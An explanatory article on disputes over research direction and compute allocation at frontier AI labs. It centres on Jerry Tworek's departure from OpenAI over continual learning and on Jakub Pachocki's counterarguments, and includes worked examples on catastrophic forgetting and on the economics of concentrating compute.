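# Disputes over research direction at frontier AI labs and the departure of senior researchers

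## How a frontier lab decides what to research

A frontier lab is a company that trains some of the world's most capable AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. Their researchers have many more ideas than the companies can test, so every lab has to choose among them, and researchers whose ideas are rejected do not always accept the decision. A research-direction dispute is a disagreement about which research a lab should staff and fund. Such disputes often overlap with disputes about pay or conduct.

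Several senior researchers have left their labs after losing such a dispute, but it is hard to say how many, because counts of departures can include people who left for other reasons. 智东西's *OpenAI乱套了，11员大将集体跑路* (2026), a Chinese report on turnover at OpenAI, listed at least 11 senior executives and project leaders who left between April and mid-July 2026. One of them, Fidji Simo, who ran the company's products, stepped down because of her health.

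### The models in question

Most of the arguments concern large language models and what might extend or replace them. Building one begins with pretraining, in which the model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. A training program adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make later predictions slightly better. Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model attempts tasks such as mathematics or programming problems, an automatic check or a human judge scores the attempts, and further training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

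A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a problem in written steps before it answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki says there is evidence that AI models* describes training such models in two stages, starting with pretraining. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) says he became confident in the method in mid-2023, when an internal project named RLSlow gave the first results that persuaded him it would scale. Language models trained further by reinforcement learning are now the main approach at the leading labs and get most of the compute, though in 2023 the reasoning part of that approach was one internal project at OpenAI.

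A model's architecture is the design of its internal computation. Nearly all current language models use some version of the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. In these models, each token draws information from the tokens before it. Trying a very different architecture normally requires pretraining a new model from scratch, because the old parameters do not fit the new design. A separate goal is continual learning, in which a model keeps learning from new data without losing what it already knows. Exploratory research is work outside the main approach that has a high chance of failure and no product date.

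### Why compute is scarce, and who gets it

Compute is the processing capacity needed to train, test and run models. Labs use much the same stock of chips to answer users' questions, train the next flagship model and run experiments that may lead nowhere. Spending more eases the shortage but doesn't end it. Alphabet, Google's parent company, is putting hundreds of billions of dollars into infrastructure that must serve its customers' models as well as its own, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that this spending had turned the company's cash flow negative for the first time. Demand inside the labs is also growing. OpenAI's researchers now have AI agents to help them, and the number of experiments per researcher reached a record in mid-August 2026, according to company figures in Fortune (2026). Agents make research labour cheaper but don't add chips, so if anything they lengthen the wait for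 compute.

A rule of thumb gives a sense of the costs. Pretraining takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a small model with one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens of text takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. Training a model a hundred times larger on a hundred times as much text takes ten thousand times as many. A lab can therefore run many small tests but very few large ones. Small tests can mislead, because an improvement in a small model may vanish in a large one. If the small model shows no improvement, the idea may be wrong, or it may only work at a size the researcher lacked the compute to test. Even a vice-president with a persuasive proposal may never learn whether it was right without a sizeable share of the lab's compute.

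OpenAI's researchers have to apply to top executives for computing "credits", and other large technology companies work in a similar way, according to *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits*, an early 2026 Financial Times article published in The Irish Times. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI set compute budgets at quarterly meetings, and that a team with a new project between meetings could ask for extra, or "flex", compute.

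The same article is the best evidence that a senior title does not guarantee compute, even when the company has publicly promised it. The article concerned OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on how to control future AI systems smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist, co-led the team, and OpenAI had publicly promised it 20% of the compute the company had secured by July 2023. Fortune's sources said that the team never received anything close to that and that senior managers routinely rejected its flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. A chief scientist in better standing might have received more, since Sutskever's position was weak for part of this period after he voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023.

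By early 2026, the complaints came from researchers working on things other than language models. Several people close to OpenAI told the Financial Times that these researchers often had their requests refused or were given too little to validate their work. Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, responded on the record that long-term, foundational research "continues to account for the majority of our compute and investment". Both statements can be true, because much foundational research is on language models and Chen's statement does not separate it from the work outside the main approach that the complaints concerned.

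### The people who decide

In the formal hierarchy, a chief executive sets the company's priorities and can overrule everyone below. A chief scientist sets or advises on long-term research direction, and a chief research officer manages the research staff and their projects. The board appoints the chief executive and can dismiss them, as OpenAI's board briefly did in 2023, but directors do not usually divide compute among teams. Google DeepMind answers to a parent company, and Meta's lab answers to a controlling shareholder.

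At OpenAI, Altman is chief executive, Pachocki chief scientist and Chen chief research officer. Chen's part in compute allocation is the best documented. The podcast interview *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025) presents him as one of the people who decide which ideas get compute in a lab of 500 people, where he has to rank about 300 projects. Altman intervenes less often and more bluntly. In December 2025, after Google's Gemini 3 had beaten OpenAI's models on independent benchmarks, he declared a "code red" over the need to improve ChatGPT. Greg Brockman, the company's president, also speaks publicly for its research choices. In Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, he defended the decision to concentrate on language models, after the company had given up video generation. OpenAI's AI agents do not make these decisions so far, and the company wrote in September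 2026 that "people still set our research priorities".

On 5 August 2026, DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis stepped down as the unit's chief executive to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously chief technology officer, now runs the unit as senior vice-president and reports to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet. Kavukcuoglu's remit, as quoted by 9to5Google (2026), covers Gemini model development, frontier research, and the app and developer teams, so one person weighs speculative research against the product schedule.

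Titles at Google are a poor guide to who decides. When Google made Jeff Dean its chief scientist in 2023, Pichai wrote only that Dean would "help set the future direction of our AI research" and would report to him. Dean's departure became public on the same day as Hassabis's move. Peers, in *What Google’s AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession*, argued that Hassabis's change of title meant little because Kavukcuoglu had already been running DeepMind from day to day. But three engineers at the lab told Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, that power was moving from London to Google's headquarters in California. A Google spokesperson denied this and said that DeepMind would keep its research autonomy.

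Meta is the clearest case of one person's control. Mark Zuckerberg is chief executive and holds a majority of the shareholder votes. *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) summarises a podcast on which he and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, traced the company's Superintelligence Labs to a single phone call. Zuckerberg went ahead even though Meta's finance chief had warned that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms". In July 2025 he named Shengjia Zhao, formerly of OpenAI, the new lab's chief scientist. *New Meta AI research chief says the next frontier is AI agents* (Hale, 2026) reports Dawn Song's appointment as vice-president of AI research.

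Anthropic has no parent company. Dario Amodei, one of its founders, is chief executive. Jared Kaplan, another founder, was its chief science officer in 2025.

### The course of a dispute

A dispute usually starts with a proposal that nobody rejects outright. A researcher with an idea, and perhaps some small-scale results, asks for staff and compute. The lab then ranks the proposal against everyone else's, either at a budget meeting or as a request between meetings.

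At this point, a grant too small to settle whether the idea works is more awkward than a refusal, which is at least clear. The researcher spends months on the project and gets an ambiguous result. The researcher then says the test was too small, while the executive says the idea had its chance. One former senior OpenAI employee told the Financial Times that there was "theoretically" some willingness to do other kinds of research, but that getting resources for it was very hard.

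The next step is to appeal to the executives, who made or approved the allocation and have usually staked their own reputations on the main approach. They are therefore not neutral, though they may still be right. When Jerry Tworek, who led OpenAI's work on reasoning, asked for more compute and staff for continual learning, his appeals ended in a stand-off with Pachocki. According to people familiar with the dispute, Pachocki objected to the method on technical grounds and also preferred language models.

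The researcher may accept the ruling and work on something else. This is probably the most common outcome, but almost nobody outside the lab hears about it, so the public record heavily overrepresents disputes that ended badly.

The lab may instead reorganise. One DeepMind engineer described Google's standard response to a failing project as "a huge reorg, a reallocation of compute and priorities". Reorganisation can also cause departures. 智东西 attributed the 2026 exits from OpenAI to the company's earlier decision to concentrate resources by downgrading or closing work on video generation, hardware and AI for science.

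The researcher may instead leave to join a rival or found a company, and can do so without breaking with the lab. Dean and three colleagues founded Discovery Loop, which aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering. Alphabet is a founding investor and will supply the company's cloud computing.

### What outsiders can learn about a departure

Labs settle these matters in private, so outsiders know about them only from a few kinds of source. In a farewell post, a researcher gives the reason they are willing to make public. These posts tend to be polite, because the writer may still own shares in the company, may have signed an agreement not to disparage it, and will want to work with or hire former colleagues. Company announcements are polite too. Pichai and Hassabis (2026), in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, published their messages to staff on Google's blog,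 presumably with investors in mind, and Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) called the tone a "positive spin". The date of a departure can also be misleading. According to Albergotti (2026), in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*, Tulloch put off leaving until the company had launched its Muse models, so whatever led him to leave happened earlier.

Alex Turner, a safety researcher who resigned from DeepMind in June 2026 over a Pentagon contract, wrote bluntly in public that months of internal advocacy had made no progress. A post like that loses its author goodwill, which is some reason to take it seriously, but it is still one side's account.

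Researchers often explain more about why they left in interviews than in farewell announcements. Pichai told staff that Dean wanted "to try something new". Dean told the New York Times that his new team might make decisions "not necessarily in the company's purist financial interests", which is closer to a reason. Researchers can be more frank in interviews months or years later, but by then they are often raising money for the idea their old employer turned down, and people tend to remember arguments as neater than they were.

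Unnamed colleagues can describe what nobody will say on the record, such as who refused a request and why. They have reason to stay unnamed. After OpenAI dismissed several safety researchers in 2026 over an alleged breach of trust, the researchers said their colleagues would now be afraid to raise concerns (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*). But people who talk to reporters usually favor one side, and those who are content with a decision have little reason to call. The Financial Times spoke to ten current and former OpenAI employees, which is a good number, but ten people would tend to agree with one another if they all came from teams that had lost resources. Company denials need the same caution. After the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models, the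 company replied that the team still existed. Constantin (2026) had to present both versions in *OpenAI preparedness team*.

Leaked memos are good evidence of what an executive decided and when, but weaker evidence of why. In July 2026 Wired reported a memo in which Chen moved OpenAI's safety teams under a new vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving, but it is unclear whether he left because of the reorganisation or Chen reorganised because he was leaving. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, put the restructuring first in the body and the exit first in the line under the headline.

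Sworn testimony is the strongest kind of evidence, because lying carries a legal penalty and opposing lawyers can press for documents. But it is rare, arrives late, and covers only the subject of the lawsuit. Sutskever gave a deposition in Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI in October 2025, nearly two years after the board voted to dismiss Altman. He testified that he had written a 52-page memo against Altman for the board's independent directors, and that much of its material came from Murati.

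## The dispute between Jerry Tworek and Jakub Pachocki at OpenAI

Jerry Tworek joined OpenAI in 2019, when it had about thirty employees, and resigned in January 2026 as a vice-president of research. He had worked on GPT-4, ChatGPT and the company's first coding models. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI loses top AI researcher Jerry Tworek after seven years*, he belonged to the core group behind o1 and o3, its early reasoning models, and most recently ran the reasoning team. He had therefore already succeeded with one new approach when he asked for compute to try another.

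Jakub Pachocki was OpenAI's research director until May 2024, when he replaced Ilya Sutskever as chief scientist, as Metz (2024) reported in *Key player in on-again, off-again ouster of OpenAI CEO*. Like Tworek, he had backed reasoning models and helped build them, but the two disagreed about what should come next.

### What is on the record

Tworek announced his departure on 5 January. In a post on X, quoted in Panda's *OpenAI reasoning chief Jerry Tworek quits after 7 years* (2026), he wrote that he wanted to explore "types of research that are hard to do at OpenAI". Those words do not show that anyone had refused him anything. He went further a few days later in an interview for the technology podcast Core Memory. According to the hosts' summary in Core Memory's *He Left OpenAI To Think Bigger* (2026), he found it hard to keep doing high-risk, pioneering work as OpenAI grew more conservative.

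The accounts of the refusals and the stand-off with Pachocki, by contrast, come from unnamed sources in the Financial Times article in The Irish Times. People close to Tworek described the rejected appeals, and people familiar with the dispute described Pachocki's doubts about the method and his preference for the existing architecture. The first group presumably sympathised with Tworek, but the second group's account is more favourable to Pachocki, so the reporters may have heard from both sides.

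Even so, the article doesn't include how much Tworek asked for, a description of his method or the date of the stand-off, so an outsider can't judge from it whether Pachocki's objection was sound. As printed in the newspaper, Mark Chen's denial that long-term research had lost out did not address Tworek's project.

It is also unclear how much of the dispute was about science. The Decoder took the farewell post as a dig at Sam Altman's focus on products and revenue, and the Financial Times presented the departure as one result of a shift of resources towards ChatGPT. But a chief scientist might well refuse compute to a method he thinks is wrong, even at a lab with no products. Both explanations may be true, if commercial pressure made compute scarce and Pachocki decided on scientific grounds who went without. The evidence for a scientific disagreement is a single sentence attributed to unnamed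 people, though both men's later public statements fit it well.

### Why new training can erase old abilities

Tworek wanted to work on continual learning, which is difficult because a neural network stores all its abilities in one shared set of parameters. Adjusting those parameters to teach it one thing can make it worse at another. When this is severe, researchers call it catastrophic forgetting.

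A model with only two parameters is enough to show the effect. Suppose it predicts whether an animal can fly, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. It has two inputs: *b*, which is 1 for any bird, and *p*, which is 1 only for a penguin. The parameters are *u* and *v*:

prediction = (*u* × *b*) + (*v* × *p*)

Both parameters start at zero, and the first round of training uses only robins. A robin has *b* = 1 and *p* = 0, and the right answer is 1, so training raises *u* to 1 and leaves *v* at 0. The second round uses only penguins, for which both inputs are 1 and the right answer is 0. The model at first predicts 1, which is wrong. Training then corrects each parameter in proportion to the error and to that parameter's input:

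change in parameter = −(step size) × (prediction − right answer) × input

Since both inputs are 1, both parameters fall by the same amount at each step. They stop when the prediction for penguins reaches 0, at *u* = 0.5 and *v* = −0.5. The prediction for penguins is now correct, but the prediction for robins has dropped from 1 to 0.5, even though the second round contained no robins.

| Training so far | *u* | *v* | Robin (should be 1) | Penguin (should be 0) |
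|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robins only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Then penguins only | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Then many alternating rounds of each | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The last row shows that the order of the data caused the damage, not the size of the model. If the rounds alternate, the error on robins after each round of penguins falls from 0.5 to 0.25 to 0.125 and on towards zero, so the model had room for both facts.

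Pretraining largely avoids the problem because the lab shuffles its text, so every subject keeps appearing throughout training. Once a model is in use, new information arrives in sequence. To train it safely on this week's events, a lab has to mix in a sample of older data, which takes extra compute, and which abilities a given sample will protect is hard to predict. Engineers can instead keep the parameters most important to old abilities nearly fixed, or freeze the whole network and train a small add-on. These methods partly work, but the more a lab protects, the less the model can learn.

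Networks can also fail in the opposite way. A network that trains for long enough on changing data can gradually lose its ability to learn anything new, which researchers call loss of plasticity. A complete solution would have to deal with both failures.

### What labs do instead

Labs mostly avoid the problem by leaving a model's parameters unchanged after release and giving it new information as text. A language model given three sentences that use an invented word can usually write a fourth that uses the word correctly, although its parameters have not changed. This is called in-context learning, and the text that the model can take in at once is called its context.

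A long context can hold a whole code base or months of correspondence. But in a standard transformer, doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples the computation needed to relate its tokens to one another. Models can also miss information in the middle of a very long text. When the context is cleared, the model loses whatever it learned from it.

Stored notes avoid that last problem. The model saves what it has found out to a file and reads it at the start of the next session. This works well for facts, such as that a supplier's database rejects American dates, but much less well for skills. A good programmer would struggle to write down what makes them quick at finding bugs, and a model has the same difficulty. A mistaken note can also mislead the model in every later session.

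In retrieval, a program searches an almost unlimited store of documents and adds the relevant ones to the context. But a document helps only if a query finds it, and a model may never produce the right query if it can't identify what information is missing.

Periodic retraining is the only one of these methods that changes the parameters, so it can teach the model skills. But it is slow and expensive, and the model doesn't change between versions. It also produces one model for everybody, so a lab can't simply train on what one customer's agent learned from that customer's private files. One advantage of the delay is that the lab can test a fixed model before releasing it. A model that changed every day would need continuous testing, a drawback of Tworek's goal that has received much less attention than its benefits.

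### Tworek's case

Tworek thinks these substitutes leave out something essential. He told Core Memory that people learn while they act and have no separate learning mode. According to The Decoder's article on the interview, *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled*, he called continual learning one of the last building blocks missing before artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual work.

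His most concrete argument is that current models don't learn from failure. "If they fail, you get kind of hopeless pretty quickly," he said on another podcast, Unsupervised Learning, as quoted in The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher says current AI models can't learn from mistakes*. During reinforcement learning, a failed attempt at a problem helps to change the model's parameters, so the next attempt comes from a slightly different model. After release, the parameters stop changing. An agent that has spent six hours on the wrong idea has a record of those hours in its context, but it starts the seventh with the same parameters. Tworek said he would not call a system AGI unless it could get itself unstuck.

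He also revised his opinion of his own work. He had once expected that scaling up reinforcement learning would lead directly to AGI, but by January 2026 he thought AGI would also require continual learning and multimodal perception (handling images and sound as well as text). This counts in his favour, because researchers rarely downgrade the method that made their name, but he was also about to start a company based on the new view. He still expected AGI by 2029.

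He was also interested in architectures. He accepted that the transformer could still improve, but he found entirely new designs more interesting and thought the large labs were generally too cautious to try them. This may explain some of the trouble over compute, because each new design needs its own pretraining run. If his proposal at OpenAI combined a new architecture with a new way of learning, it was even riskier, because a disappointing result would not have shown which of the two was responsible.

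### Pachocki's case

Pachocki does not discuss Tworek by name in the statements quoted here. He answered the argument most fully in April 2026 on the same podcast, in Unsupervised Learning's *OpenAI’s Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code* (2026). The host brought up the new labs devoted to continual learning and mentioned that some people had left OpenAI to pursue it. Pachocki replied that he was "a little confused" by the movement, according to The Transcript Desk's copyedited transcript.

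He was confused because, in his view, language models already learn continually in context. He traced the excitement about them to that ability, which OpenAI described in its 2020 paper on GPT-3. He said the company scaled up its models largely because larger ones learned better in context, and that it uses reinforcement learning to make them do so more efficiently. He added that adapting a model through its context takes less data than reinforcement learning does, and that he expected in-context learning to get much better. He said continual learning "is exactly what we are working toward".

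He also explained differently why agents get stuck. He thought much of the solution was for models to become intelligent enough to recognise whether they were making progress, and some of it was simply to give them access to the right files and tools. Neither requires the parameters to change during use. He acknowledged that there were "certainly more ideas and steps to take", but held that scaling pretraining and reinforcement learning had produced most of the progress so far.

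Both men regard continual learning as essential. Part of their disagreement is about what the term covers, and the rest is about whether a model can learn everything important through its context. Their joint work on o1 is a difficulty for Pachocki, because turning GPT-4 into o1 took reinforcement learning, which changed the parameters, rather than a longer prompt. Pachocki could reply that this shows only that some skills have to go into the parameters at some point, and that a lab can put them there before each release. Whether that is enough depends on how much of what a model needs to learn after release is skill rather than information, and neither man has offered a measurement of that.

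Pachocki's way of dividing compute would also have counted against the proposal. He told the podcast that OpenAI reserves a large share for the methods it considers most scalable, even when spreading the compute more widely would bring some small gains sooner. Before backing a method, he asks whether the lab understands it, whether it will scale and whether later work can build on it. An untried learning algorithm would do badly on the first two questions because nobody has yet run it at scale. His September 2026 essay partly explains why this didn't worry him. He described OpenAI's new algorithms there as largely "discoveries along the path of scaling". Someone who believes that would expect work on scaling to lead to missing capabilities such as continual learning, and would see less need for a separate programme to look for them.

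### After the split

OpenAI's chosen direction did well in the months that followed. In autumn 2025 the company had set a goal of building an automated "research intern" by September 2026, and it met that goal. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Meeting the goal is good evidence for Pachocki's belief that the main approach could still produce much more progress.

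The same publication includes a figure more relevant to Tworek's complaint. Of the tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully and that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI did not break down the interventions by cause. Some agents may have been stuck in the way Tworek described, while others may have had vague instructions, which learning from failure would not fix. In any case, the success of OpenAI's method does not test the one Tworek favored, which the company declined to fund at the scale he wanted.

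Other people, including some at OpenAI, had come to share Tworek's interest. Palazzolo, in *Why Some Researchers at OpenAI, Thinking Machines and Amazon Want to Change*, listed continual learning among the ideas circulating at those companies. Investors also funded alternatives. Fortune (2026) reported that Adaption Labs, co-founded by Sara Hooker, raised $50 million for models that adapt as they work. According to The Decoder, Flapping Airplanes raised $180 million for models that learn from far less data. The founders of Engram, another company, said on a podcast run by the investment firm Sequoia Capital that they imagined everyone having a personal model that never stops training.

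Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning and co-founder of the company Oak Lab, made the boldest claim in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, where he called catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backprop, an algorithm from his research group. The algorithm repeatedly resets a few little-used units in a network so they can learn again. This directly addresses loss of plasticity, but it is less clear how it would stop new training from overwriting heavily used parameters. Oak Lab aims to build a trillion-parameter model that keeps learning. No one has built one yet, so Sutton's claim is still a prediction, and his company has a stake in it.

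Tworek founded a company, Core Automation, within weeks of leaving. According to The Decoder, its stated goal is to become "the most automated AI lab in the world", beginning with its own research, and it is developing learning algorithms to go beyond pretraining and reinforcement learning, as well as architectures meant to scale better than the transformer. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, said Core Automation intends to build systems that keep learning from experience after deployment. Despite their dispute, Pachocki shares the goal of automating AI research, and aims for OpenAI to have a full automated researcher by March 2028.

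Core Automation at first sought up to $1 billion. In August 2026, Axios (2026) found a regulatory filing for a round of up to $500 million and reported that the company had hired many people from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other labs. The two sums may refer to different rounds, so the smaller one doesn't necessarily mean that investors had become less interested. Sacra found no commercial product or public access to a model as of May, which is unsurprising for a lab that was a few months old and trying to replace both the standard architecture and the standard training method. The company's record so far is limited to fundraising efforts and hiring, which can't show whether Tworek's method works.

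## The view that a lab should put most of its compute behind one approach

OpenAI could have been right to refuse Tworek even if his idea was good. A lab can't test every good idea, and some research leaders think it should put most of its compute behind one approach and accept that some promising alternatives will go untested.

### The case for concentration

Pachocki traces OpenAI's version of this view to around 2017. Several of its projects had kept improving as researchers gave them more compute, including robotics, programs that learned by playing against themselves, and a language model that preceded the GPT series. The company then sought much more compute than it had planned for and organised its research around "a small number of very scalable directions". He writes that its leaders believed this was the only way to stay at the frontier. But he calls the language model the most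 notable of those projects only "in retrospect", which complicates his argument because it means OpenAI came across its main approach while it was still working on several.

Much of the case is that compute is too scarce to spread widely. OpenAI's research leaders have about 300 projects to consider. An equal split would give each project a third of one per cent of the compute, which is too little for a large experiment. The company also has little idle compute. On 7 August 2026 it restricted work on GPT-6 Astra, its newest model at the time, because early evidence suggested that Astra might be dangerously good at hacking. Over the following week, compute for Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed, but researchers running other models took up about 85% of the compute this freed. Giving compute to an exploratory project therefore usually means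 taking it from someone who has a use for it.

Competition makes it harder to justify giving a large share of compute to an experiment. In the Financial Times report in The Irish Times, a former OpenAI employee described a "crazy, cut-throat race" among companies that want to have the best model every quarter, and said this often forces them to stick to what they know best. An experiment that occupies a lab's largest cluster for three months can make the lab miss a release, and if the experiment fails, the lab has nothing to release instead.

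Someone also has to decide which projects get compute. Chen said in *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* that every one to two months he and Pachocki go through a large spreadsheet of all the projects, try to understand each one, and rank them. Researchers try to get around the ranking with "backroom deals" for chips. Chen thinks good leadership includes telling a team plainly that the lab can't fund its project for now. He also sees the allocation as a way to show 500 people which projects matter most.

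His best example is the work on reasoning. In Latent Space's *OpenAI’s Research Playbook* (2026), he recalled that colleagues asked when the work began, "Why do something when you have a machine that works?" He credited Pachocki, Sutskever and others with the conviction to go ahead, and said it took a lot of steering to persuade the whole company. In this case, strong authority at the top helped a new approach against an established one. But reasoning was then the unpopular alternative, and a rule of backing whatever already works would have ended it. OpenAI's leaders were right to make an exception for reasoning, but this is only weak evidence that they will recognise the next approach that deserves one.

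OpenAI's plan to automate AI research adds an argument about timing. Pachocki expects AI systems to do more and more of the work of improving AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement. He writes that OpenAI directs its research towards this because it sees no other way to remain at the frontier. For the same reason, the company doesn't prioritize mathematics, although he believes that extra attention to it would improve its models' mathematical ability. In June 2026 Chen told Latent Space that there were new bets to make before models could sustain research on their own, but "probably not that many". If he is right, a lab should reach that point as fast as it can and leave most of the remaining ideas to its automated researchers.

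This argument assumes that the main approach can produce an automated researcher. If such a researcher has to be able to learn continually, putting off work on continual learning will delay it. Chen was unsure that continual learning is "a basic primitive that you have to unlock", and said there were many other techniques to try. Automated researchers will also need compute for their experiments. OpenAI expects that compute may become a more important limit as other bottlenecks ease, so an experiment that the lab doesn't have enough compute for today may be no easier to run in 2028.

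### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a lab has 10 units of compute left to allocate. On the main approach, they would bring a gain of 10. A rival idea needs all 10 units for a clear test, and has a 5% chance of bringing a gain of 300:

expected gain = 0.05 × 300 = 15

Since 15 is more than 10, the lab should apparently run the test. But if the new method works, competitors will study the product, hire some of the people who built it, and make their own versions. Suppose they copy half the gain, so that the lab keeps only the other half:

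expected gain to the lab = 0.5 × 15 = 7.5

The lab now does better with the main approach, so it rationally refuses an idea that its own executives consider more valuable. Giving the rival idea 5 units as a compromise would not produce an answer, because the test needs 10.

| Use of the last 10 units | Expected gain to the lab | Expected gain to all labs together |
|---|---|---|
| All on the main approach | 10 | 10 |
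| All on the rival idea | 7.5 | 15 |
| 5 on each | 5 | 5 |

The last row assumes that half the compute brings half the gain on the main approach. Under that assumption, the compromise is the worst option for everybody. Researchers at OpenAI complained that they got too little compute to validate their work, and anyone who believes in concentrating compute on one approach should dislike those small allocations as much as the researchers did.

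The decision is also very sensitive to the odds. With these numbers the lab breaks even when the rival idea has a 6.7% chance of success, so it should refuse at 5% and accept at 7%. Nobody can estimate the chances of an untested method that precisely. A researcher and a chief scientist could agree about everything else in the example and still reach opposite conclusions, and more discussion would be unlikely to help. This is probably the best reason for letting one person make the final decision, although that decision is partly a guess.

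The refusal depends on assuming that competitors copy only the new method, which favours the main approach. If they also copied half the gain from the main approach, the lab would keep 5 from the main approach and 7.5 from the rival idea, so it should run the test. The assumption is reasonable where progress on the main approach consists of many small engineering improvements that outsiders can't see. A new idea may be easier to describe and therefore to copy. Chen said that a lab couldn't now do without models that think before they answer, which suggests that OpenAI's once unpopular idea has spread widely.

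However, Chen also argued that the lab that finds the next major method gets to shape its development and comes to understand the research around it. If that advantage lets the lab keep more than two-thirds of the gain, the test in the example is worth running. His argument is therefore a reason for OpenAI to take more of these risks than the example alone would justify.

### The "code red" and the complaints

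Chen described the ranking in a podcast interview released on 1 December 2025. He also warned against getting caught up in competition, because a small update might put a lab ahead for only a few weeks or months. The same day, Altman sent staff the "code red" memo. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reported that he called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT and would allow delays to other work. Goldman (2025) noted that Google had declared its own code red over ChatGPT three years earlier.

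Altman wanted ChatGPT to be faster, more reliable, more personal and able to answer a wider range of questions. The company held daily calls and temporarily moved people between teams, according to Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a ‘code red’*. According to PPC Land, he postponed advertising, AI agents for health and shopping, and a personal assistant named Pulse, all of which were products or sources of revenue. The memo is good evidence that Altman was willing to concentrate the company's staff on one product, but it doesn't show that he took compute from exploratory research.

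People who talked to the Financial Times said the teams behind Sora, which generated video, and DALL-E, which generated images, felt neglected and short of resources because executives considered their work less relevant to ChatGPT. One person added that OpenAI had wound down other projects unrelated to language models over the previous year. The article appeared in The Irish Times about two months after the memo, so some of this must have begun before the code red.

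Chen rejected the article's account of a retreat from long-term research. He said that such research took most of OpenAI's compute and investment, and that it included "hundreds of bottom-up projects" on questions beyond any single product. He had made a similar claim on the podcast, where he said that exploration used more compute than "training the actual artifact", meaning the finished model. This is plausible, because a lab runs many experiments before it commits to a final training run, but it does not answer the complaint, because nearly all of those experiments could be on language models. In another invented example, a lab spends 39% of its research compute on final training runs, 60% on experiments to improve its language models, and 1% on everything else. That lab would use more compute for exploration than for final training, as Chen said, but the complaints of the people sharing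 the 1% would still be true.

Chen's later account suggests that the lab had become more selective. In June 2026 he told Latent Space that OpenAI was "focusing our bets" and that he was directing compute more firmly than before. OpenAI had three main research divisions, which covered pretraining, reinforcement learning, and alignment combined with post-training. Each was to have perhaps three to five bets in the main plan, or nine to fifteen in all. Chen gives these bets large blocks of compute and lets managers distribute a smaller, flexible pool to projects they believe in. An unusual idea could start with compute from that pool, and Chen said that some work the lab's leaders had not planned later became central to its research. He did not say how big the pool was, so it is unclear whether a sympathetic manager could support an idea that needs a large test.

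### The cuts of 2026

Concentrating on one goal makes a lab faster, but it also makes choosing the wrong goal more harmful. By March 2026, less than four months after rallying around its consumer chatbot, OpenAI had shifted its priorities to coding and office work. Simo told a company meeting that Anthropic's gains should be a "wake-up call" and that OpenAI had to improve its products for business customers. "We cannot miss this moment because we are distracted by side quests," she said, as reported in Quartz's *OpenAI's top executives are shifting focus toward coding and enterprise*. Altman and Chen were already choosing which work to cut.

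Sora was the largest cut. On 24 March OpenAI announced that it would close the video app, which it had launched the previous September. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that Sora was using a significant amount of compute and that downloads had fallen by 45% by January. Disney's deal to license more than 200 characters and invest $1 billion in OpenAI also collapsed. At the same staff meeting, Altman gave up his oversight of safety and security to spend more time raising money and securing data centres, a sign of how badly the company wanted compute.

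Sora cost roughly $1 million a day to run, according to The Next Web's *Three more senior executives leave OpenAI*, and its users had fallen from a peak of about a million to fewer than 500,000. At about $365 million a year, that was under 3% of the $14 billion that OpenAI expected to lose in 2026, so freeing the chips may have mattered more than saving the money. OpenAI had other reasons too, and might have closed Sora even with no shortage of compute. Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) connected the closure with a coming share listing and with complaints about deepfakes and copyright.

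An OpenAI spokesperson said the Sora researchers would continue to work on world simulation, which means training a model to predict how physical scenes change, and would apply it to robotics. Bill Peebles, who led the team, nevertheless announced on 17 April that he was leaving. In a farewell note quoted by The Verge, he wrote that it was tempting to "mode collapse to the most important thing". Mode collapse is a fault in which a generative model produces only a few kinds of output. He added that "cultivating entropy", or variety, "is the only way for a research lab to thrive long-term".

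智东西 quoted this warning as a blunt judgement on the cuts, but the rest of the note was much friendlier. Peebles thanked Altman, Chen and Pachocki for letting his team pursue ideas away from the main roadmap, and wrote that Altman "deeply understands" the need for variety. He may have been polite, but he did not say that anyone had refused him compute. The complaints about resources came from unnamed people familiar with the Sora and DALL-E teams.

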